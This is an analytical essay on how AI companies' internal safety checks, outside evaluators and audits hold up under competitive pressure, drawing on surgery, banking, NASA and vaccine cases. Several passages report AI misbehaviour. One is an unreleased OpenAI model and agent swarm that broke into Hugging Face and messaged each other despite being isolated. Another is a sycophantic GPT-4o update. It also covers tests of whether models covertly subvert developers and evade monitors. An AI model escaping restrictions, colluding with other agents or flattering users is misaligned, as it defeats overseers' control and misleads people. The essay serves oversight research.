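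Nobody has said who qualifies as an auditor under the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was examining, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Desai's own company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the National Law Review reaches much the same conclusion. It adds that companies need not publish the audits, and that the Accord has no rule on what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious.

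A company could therefore meet every deadline with a friendly auditor, a few hand-picked controls and a report that only seven people read. The Accord still helps a safety team, because a director on the new committee can ask to see the auditor's report, and an executive who wants to skip the audit has to explain why the company is breaking a promise its leaders made at the White House.

### Evaluators inside the companies

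An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access to its staff, systems or unreleased models. Companies had long invited outsiders to test models, but those testers mostly saw the finished product. In their September pledges, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators the same access as an employee.

Anthropic announced its first such agreement, with METR, on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices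 without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

The agreement is part of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level of access, so the generous terms aren't evidence of how Anthropic treats outside reviewers in general. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

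OpenAI, by contrast, published the principles it wanted assessors to follow on 22 September, including that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has its own task and terms.

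| Agreement | Subject | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff | Close to that of the company's risk teams | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
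| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | Samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and monitoring records | Subject to OpenAI's disclosure periods |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Own editorial control, but with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
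| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Embedded researchers | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo has the most precisely defined task. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi, who compares all four agreements, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo faces a stricter rule on what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

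METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Under these terms, Transluce staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the raw reasoning that models write out before they answer. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take complaints about access directly to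 the committee. This is the clearest case in the four agreements of an outsider supporting an internal check, because the directors who can stop a release will receive evidence that executives haven't edited.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting concerns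 quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly committed to far more.

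OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. It expects the relationships to deepen, and it says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, calls the access "deep" and says it covers the tools most important for judging key safety claims. The reply has some merit, because an assessor who wants to know whether a model misbehaved during training needs the training records far more than the company's chat messages, and OpenAI is providing some of the training records.

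But the defence doesn't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the question that matters most for internal checks. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments examines this. If executives rushed a safety committee or withheld papers from it, the evidence would be in messages, meeting records and interviews with people whom management hadn't chosen. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers safety practices, and METR's staff can see much more of how the company works. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

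Even so, METR's team has only six people. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, whereas six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The team won't be able to read everything. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Six permanent staff can do better, especially if they choose a few important decisions and follow each from the first test result to the final approval.

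### What the law requires

Any company can end these agreements or let them lapse. David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, thinks government should make backup protections an expectation. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he compares AI development to aviation, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other safeguards catch the mistake.

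Several states require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but Crowell & Moring single out Illinois for requiring safety audits. In June, OpenAI proposed turning the Illinois law, SB 315, into federal rules, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. SB 315 is too new to have a record. Its advantage over the Accord is that a company can't drop a statutory audit just because competition has become fiercer. The audits' value will still depend on how qualified the auditors are and who reads their reports.

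California has started to address auditors' qualifications. Crowell & Moring report that in October 2026 the state enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. OpenAI had supported two bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for auditors. California statutes signed in the autumn ordinarily take effect in January at the earliest, so companies that hire an auditor by the Accord's 31 December deadline will have to choose one before the state process can help them.

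Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to punish whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

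That channel supports an internal check directly, because the board may hear about a bypassed review from the people who saw it happen. But an engineer on a product team could see the same thing and not be covered by this protection. The law also doesn't list embedded evaluators as recipients, so an employee who confides in METR or Apollo relies mostly on the company's goodwill. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a small amendment and would make it much safer for staff to talk to them.

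The EU's code of practice requires signatories to have someone assess risk management and report to the board, and to say who oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who monitors that work. Signing is optional, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines a year later. The company chooses these people itself, but a regulator can ask for their names, and a chief executive who reorganises the safety team then has to explain to the Commission who took over its work.

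### Auditors whom the company chooses

An auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator can want to be invited back as much as it wants a fee. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, and OpenAI will decide how much access to give.

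Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's research may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent audit.

Public companies reduce this problem by giving the audit committee control over the auditors' work. An AI developer could similarly let its independent directors choose the evaluator, and sign a multi-year contract that only those directors can end early. Desai also proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they begin and have someone else review the quality of their work. With these measures, executives could no longer replace a critical evaluator on their own, though the evaluator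 would still not be fully independent.

### Secrets

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators will leak what they learn, because details of how a company trains its models can be both relevant to the risk and valuable to a rival. Leaks could also affect safety, since an evaluator who moves between companies could reveal who is ahead. Judging by the race model, that may make rivals less careful.

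A company can keep an evaluator's findings from the public without keeping them from its board. Under Transluce's arrangement, OpenAI can redact the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee gets everything. Every evaluator could work on those terms at little extra risk, because the directors already have a right to know the company's secrets. The public would lose some evidence and would have to trust that the committee acted on what it read. An evaluator's right to say publicly that a redaction affected the conclusions therefore matters almost as much as its right to publish.

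The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and the most serious dangers may arise before any customer uses a system. A company with a real secret could redact the technical details and still let the evaluator report that an internal model had tried to escape its restrictions.

### Delay

The agreements add little delay because they give evaluators no power to stop a release. METR can criticise a release by Anthropic but can't prevent it. Apollo's four months are slightly longer than the average gap between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, so OpenAI could release a model while Apollo was still assessing it. Outside checks like these can only work by informing someone who can delay a release.

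In the earlier worked example, reviewers under pressure caught 6 of the 10 serious errors in 100 decisions. Suppose executives overrule them on 3 of those 6, and outside backing makes the executives give way on 2 of the 3. The backing then prevents 2 more serious errors. If it also raises the total cost of delay from 100D to 150D, where D is again the cost of reviewing one decision, it is worthwhile when the average serious error costs more than 25D. If it doubles the cost of delay instead, that threshold rises to 50D. An evaluator who only reports to the board might add 10D, which would lower the threshold to 5D.

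These numbers are invented, on the assumption that the reviewers' objections are correct. Outside backing also makes it harder for executives to overrule a false alarm. A company can reduce this problem by requiring a quick second opinion from the evaluator when executives and reviewers disagree, instead of automatically giving reviewers the last word.

### Governments that are also racing

Outside support is only useful if the outsider wants the check to hold, and the US government has mixed motives. Semafor argues that the real use of early government access to AI models is to give the United States a head start, which could help with both cyberattacks and defence. Officials who want a model's capabilities for themselves may have little interest in supporting a safety committee that delays it. The administration that brokered the Accord has also refused to slow AI development, and it could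 easily lose interest in the deadlines it set.

There is good reason not to rely on Washington alone for outside checks. State attorneys general, European regulators and non-profit evaluators have different interests, so a company would find it difficult to win them all over at once. Those created by governments may not be fully independent of them, but a president who wants faster progress can't cancel the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 by himself or tell METR what to publish. Congress could override state laws, so whether a federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act keeps their protections will matter more to a company's safety reviewers than the wording of the Accord.

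## What other organisations show about review under pressure

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies make worse decisions when hurried, or how many of their mistakes reviewers catch at such times. Hospitals, banks, NASA and vaccine makers have been making high-risk decisions quickly for longer, and researchers and official inquiries have studied how they made them.

### Threat, attention and habit

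Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in much the same way, a pattern they called threat rigidity. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their article, people under threat take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company cutting jobs, define a threat as an outside event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A rival's better model would fit that definition.

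If the theory is right, a race could weaken a company's internal checks without anyone intending it, because executives would consult fewer people and make more decisions themselves. Posner and Vermeule recommend deferring to the executive in a crisis, but organisations would tend to do this even without such advice, and the executive would know less as a result.

The evidence is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based their argument on existing research, including experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than four decades later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the work that followed and found that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions and had done little to develop it. Researchers still don't know which threats make organisations rigid or under what conditions, so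 they can't say whether a race that lasts for years has the same effect as a sudden shock.

Rigidity isn't always harmful. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the inventors of threat-rigidity theory thought rigidity could be useful. A later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, concludes that habitual responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. A nurse who falls back on a resuscitation drill is probably doing the right thing, but an engineer who restarts a strangely behaving model because restarting usually fixes things may not be. Pressure therefore seems to make decisions more habitual, and whether that makes them worse depends on whether the habit suits the danger.

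A company therefore has reason to practise its reviews in calm periods. If staff have always released models on schedule and treated review as an extra, they will probably drop it when a rival gets close. They are more likely to keep it if no model has ever gone out without one, because review is then the habit. Training may also help. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, which teaches aircrews to share information and speak up to the captain, as one way to reduce rigidity.

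### Checklists in simulated crises and in ordinary surgery

Holmes argued for protocols from the example of two nurses, and a randomised trial also supports them. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team used crisis checklists in a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with the checklists and 23 per cent without them, a 74 per cent reduction (Becker's ASC Review).

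Every team did better with the checklists, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*. Because the researchers compared each team with itself, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The effect is also larger than in the worked example on review and delay, which assumed that reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors.

The trial has several weaknesses. It counted missed steps in a simulator, where no patient could die. Each team included a mock surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013), so the trial couldn't show how a real surgeon would react to a nurse reading out instructions. The teams also knew when they had a list, and may have tried harder with it. The senior researcher, Atul Gawande, had written a popular book in favour of checklists.

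The emergencies were also familiar. NEJM Clinician lists severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and heavy bleeding among them. Doctors already knew the right response to each, so somebody could write it down in advance. An AI company can do the same only for dangers it already understands.

Checklists have a less impressive record in ordinary surgery. In 2009 a study of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist reported that deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after its introduction, and hospitals around the world adopted it. Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted a checklist and the three months after, about 216,000 procedures. After adjustment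 for the patients' age and health and the type of operation, among other things, deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

The checklists may still have helped. The plausible effects range from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a rise of 3 per cent. If the checklists caused the drop in deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, they saved 6 lives in every 10,000 operations, which would easily justify the few minutes spent reading them aloud. But a benefit as large as the 2009 study found is very unlikely.

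The hospitals may not have used the checklists properly. From the summer of 2010 they reported using them in at least 98 per cent of operations, but their own staff counted, and the province required no formal team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reports the doubts of Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations, and deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. Urbach and colleagues suspect that much of this difference in deaths comes from differences between the patients who got the full checklist and those who did not. A patient who arrives bleeding heavily is more likely to die, and staff have less time to complete the checklist.

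They also suggest that staff in the earlier studies worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching, and that hospitals with good results were more likely to publish them. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the change and three had significantly more. Any of the six could have published its results as a success. One AI company's good experience with a new safety committee would be equally weak evidence that such committees work.

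The Ontario study had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist during the same months, and it relied on administrative records, which are a poor source on complications. It also doesn't contradict the simulator trial, because nearly 90 per cent of the Ontario operations were planned, and a missed step in a planned operation may rarely kill anyone.

At an AI company, a checklist is therefore most reliable when a team that has rehearsed it uses it in a known type of emergency. A compulsory form for every model release is closer to what Ontario introduced. If managers report that all releases went through review, the board learns little about how well the reviews were done, just as the Ontario government learned little from its hospitals' reports. An internal auditor could learn more by attending a few reviews unannounced.

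### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Surgical teams run through a checklist on their own work, so neither study tests a reviewer whose job is to restrain other people. Banks employ such reviewers, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 showed which banks had taken on too much risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. They measured the strength of each bank's risk management with an index of six facts:

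- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive officer of the bank
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

A statistical method weighted each fact according to how the six varied together, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights.

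Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. They also had lower "tail risk", meaning the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. A bank one standard deviation above a typical bank, enough to outscore about five banks in six, had about 11 per cent less tail risk. That difference is useful but modest. If a typical bank's shares fell 10 per cent on an average bad day, the higher-scoring bank's would have fallen just under 9 per cent.

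The pattern also held outside the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, when a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13 per cent lower the following year. Higher scores also generally went with higher profits, so there is no sign that strong risk officers made banks less profitable. The scores had no relation to share returns outside the crisis years, so investors seem to have noticed them only during the crisis. An AI company that invests in strong checks may likewise get little credit for them until something goes wrong.

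It is hard to show that the risk officers caused any of this. A bank with a cautious culture may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, even if the officer has little effect on the risks it takes. Bank cultures do seem to last. The banks with the largest share-price losses in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but a bank's culture can also change. After a bad year, for example, a frightened board might sell the bank's riskiest assets and promote its risk officer at the same time.

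After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such changes of attitude could not explain the whole pattern, although they think both explanations are partly true. It is also unclear what the risk officers stopped their banks from doing. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that link disappeared after a finer adjustment for bank size.

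The most useful lesson for AI companies is that having a risk officer is different from giving that officer some standing. Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so the title alone is little help in identifying which banks were well run. Rank and pay varied much more, and even in 2009 fewer than half of the banks had their risk officer among the five best-paid executives. The index can't show which of its six parts mattered most, but outsiders could collect the same facts about AI companies. American listed companies have to disclose what their five best-paid executives earn, so once Anthropic's shares are trading, anyone can check whether its Responsible Scaling Officer is among them.

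Banks also have long records of loan losses for estimating risk, and AI companies have nothing comparable for most of the dangers they worry about. This difference is smaller than it looks, because one explanation of the crisis is that banks relied on past losses and ignored unlikely events. The banks with stronger risk management coped better with a danger their records had not prepared them for.

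### A launch schedule and a request for photographs

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

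NASA was under pressure to prove that it could keep to a schedule. The International Space Station was late and over budget, and the agency planned to deliver an important section of the station on 19 February 2004. Meeting that date would have taken ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked whether the date had put undue pressure on staff, several senior managers firmly denied it, but the workforce disagreed. The board found that most of the evidence supported the workforce.

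NASA's original design rules didn't allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. As flights kept landing safely, managers came to see the foam as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance". In October 2002, foam struck a booster rocket. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. NASA had classed every earlier known loss from that spot as an anomaly, a serious category, but this time managers recorded only an "action" to find the cause. They set the deadline for after the next launch, then let it be delayed until after Columbia's.

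Schedule pressure can weaken a safety standard without anyone abolishing a committee or openly lowering the standard. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that when engineers can't keep up with a launch schedule, people subtly change the safety criteria, often with arguments that seem logical, so that flights can still leave on time. An AI company would be doing something similar if it reclassified a worrying test result as a follow-up task due after the release.

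While Columbia was in orbit, Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about getting military pictures of the wing. This was the first of three separate requests, according to the accident investigation board's account published by Spaceflight Now, and none of them produced a picture. A NASA case study (2013) notes that formal procedures for such requests had long existed but that people had rarely used them. The board also counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

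During the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, a team of engineers tried to work out how badly foam had damaged the wing. The accident investigation board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, but the team had a vague remit and little direct contact with the managers in charge of the mission. A safety team at an AI company could be in the same position if it reported to a committee that the chief executive rarely attended.

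NASA also had safety offices, which the board had expected to find deeply involved at every level. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and this was still true in 2003. Outside reviewers did not always do better. In 1996 an advisory panel set up by Congress examined a plan to hand much of the shuttle work to a contractor and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later another team warned that NASA's safety organisation wasn't independent enough.

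The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent technical authority to have complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them, according to Spaceflight Now's summary. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as the journalist Graham Warwick reported. The board also wanted a separate safety organisation to be able to stop preparations for a launch or step in after one. At an AI company, a similar technical authority would prevent the managers responsible for a release from changing the safety rules or granting themselves an exception.

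The inquiry is better evidence that schedule pressure weakens checks than that strong checks work. It examined one accident, and its members knew from the start that the shuttle had been lost, so the warnings may have looked clearer to them than they had to managers at the time. NASA had no second shuttle programme with the same schedule and an independent authority, so nobody can say whether such an authority would have saved the crew. Reform was also difficult. Critics whose observations SpaceRef published thought NASA's leaders had concentrated on the recommendations they had to meet before flying again and had missed chances to fix the organisation.

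The Columbia case closely matches an AI company's situation in some respects. A shuttle launch, like a major model release, was an expensive step that managers had promised for a certain date and could not easily reverse. But NASA knew much more about its hazards. In 1990 two researchers estimated that 15 per cent of the shuttle's tiled area accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors who were short of time could have started there. AI companies can't yet make such a calculation. They also have less reason than NASA did to be reassured by a run of safe launches, because each new model differs from the last more than one shuttle flight did from another.

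### How vaccine makers saved time

The American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines was under both emergency and competitive pressure, with thousands of people dying and several companies competing. It produced a vaccine faster than anyone had before. The government announced the programme, Operation Warp Speed, on 15 May 2020 and had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. The first Americans outside the trials received a vaccine on 14 December.

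The US Government Accountability Office's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that COVID-19 vaccine development had generally followed traditional practice, with some changes. The companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally do one after another.

| Step | How companies or the government saved time | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Early safety work | Some ran animal studies during human trials or used data from similar vaccines | Every company tested safety and immune response in a small group before starting large trials |
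| Human trials | Companies combined phases or ran them at the same time | Large trials of safety and effectiveness |
| Manufacturing | Factories began large-scale production before the results were in | No use of the doses outside trials until the regulator agreed |
| Follow-up | The regulator accepted about two months of monitoring after the second dose | The trials continued after authorisation |
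| Approval | The regulator gave a temporary emergency authorisation | Companies were still expected to apply for a full licence |

Early manufacturing saved time but put money at risk. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the companies would have thrown away millions of doses, and in some cases the government had agreed to bear that loss. The shorter follow-up also saved time, but it meant doctors knew less about rare or slow-to-appear side effects when they gave the first injections. The two vaccines authorised in December were about 95 per cent effective in their trials, which made that risk easier to accept.

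The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had to authorise a vaccine before anyone could use it outside a trial. It required large trials that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner". Outside experts on its vaccine committee advise the FDA but can't overrule it. The FDA was not fully independent, because it is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which ran Operation Warp Speed with the Defense Department. Even so, a vaccine company could not authorise its own product, whereas an AI company can usually approve its own release.

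One success can't prove that keeping the review was the best choice. By early February 2021 Covid-19 had killed about 449,000 people in the United States, and an earlier authorisation might have saved some of those who died while the trials were running. But production was also limited. By the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, less than a third of what they had agreed to deliver by the end of March, so skipping the review would have helped fewer people than one might expect from the death toll. AI companies can copy a finished model almost instantly if they have the computers to run it, so review is more likely to be the last thing holding up a release, and executives will feel that delay more directly.

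The programme also depended on knowledge that AI companies lack. Vaccine developers had an established sequence of trials and an agreed measure of success, which was whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Regulators could decide which steps to shorten because they knew what each step was for. An AI company that shortens a test for dangerous capabilities knows much less about what it might miss.

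The method of saving time applies better to AI developers. A company can rent computers, train its support staff and write its safety documents while reviewers are still testing a model, and accept that some of that work will be wasted if they reject the release. It can also test early versions during training so that fewer questions remain at the end. But vaccine doses could sit safely in a warehouse until the FDA decided, whereas an unreleased AI model can do damage if the company's own staff use it or an intruder steals it. The company therefore has to review the model for internal use before that use begins, even if the review for public release runs alongside other work.

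## What happened to the checks at AI companies under pressure

The record of AI companies is much shorter than NASA's, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. It includes cases where managers bypassed or rushed checks, where a company stopped training after an accident, and where a company held back models before anyone was harmed. The most informative cases are those where someone changed a decision even though the company had a lot to lose by changing it. Delaying a model that wasn't ready to sell shows little about how well a company's checks work under pressure.

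The known cases are probably a biased sample. Most of the failures became public because an employee talked to a journalist, and most of the successes because an executive announced them. Outsiders may never hear about a reviewer who quietly persuades a team to delay a release by a week to fix a model, or about one who quietly gives in. We therefore can't estimate how often checks work by counting the known cases.

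### Checks that managers bypassed, hurried or reversed

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared a Deployment Safety Board, whose approval they needed before releasing their most powerful models. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without waiting for that approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. By her account, Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, it covered only one.

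Microsoft bypassed the joint board without anyone voting to overrule it or proposing to abolish it. The directors who might have objected didn't know this had happened.

These discoveries contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman. In November 2023 three outside directors and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, removed him as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Removing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, but a staff revolt reversed the decision within days. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and even Sutskever signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

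It is unclear whether OpenAI's board was acting as a safety check when it dismissed Sam Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found that the earlier directors acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that their decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of those directors, has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were protecting their ability to oversee safety, though they were not objecting to a particular release. Few directors would risk losing the whole staff to stop one doubtful launch, so boards need a smaller power than dismissal that they can use more often.

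Hurried testing is harder to identify than a skipped approval, because the company can truthfully say that it ran every test. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that May to meet the launch date. Employees recalled that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though a member of the testing team conceded that the rushed schedule wasn't the best way to work.

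In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, since computers can run test questions much faster than people can, but automated tests mainly find problems that somebody thought to look for.

A failure later the same month illustrates this weakness. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the automated test results looked fine and users in a trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted in a public review that launching it despite the testers' concerns had been the wrong decision.

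There is less public evidence about the checks at Google and xAI. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety document in August, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. Outsiders therefore couldn't question the safety tests before either release, though the tests themselves may not have been late. Neither company appears to have described a release that its own reviewers stopped.

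### Pauses after an accident

According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week after the attack, no committee or executive could have used any power over those agents to respond, because nobody at the company knew what they had done.

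METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. A committee that reviews models before release would have been poorly placed to notice, because the agents were taking part in a test and OpenAI wasn't seeking approval for a launch. This was a monitoring failure, which is a matter for internal audit.

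Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes friction inside OpenAI over how much METR could see during the inquiry. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak part of the team that worked with METR.

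OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. According to Axios, the pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

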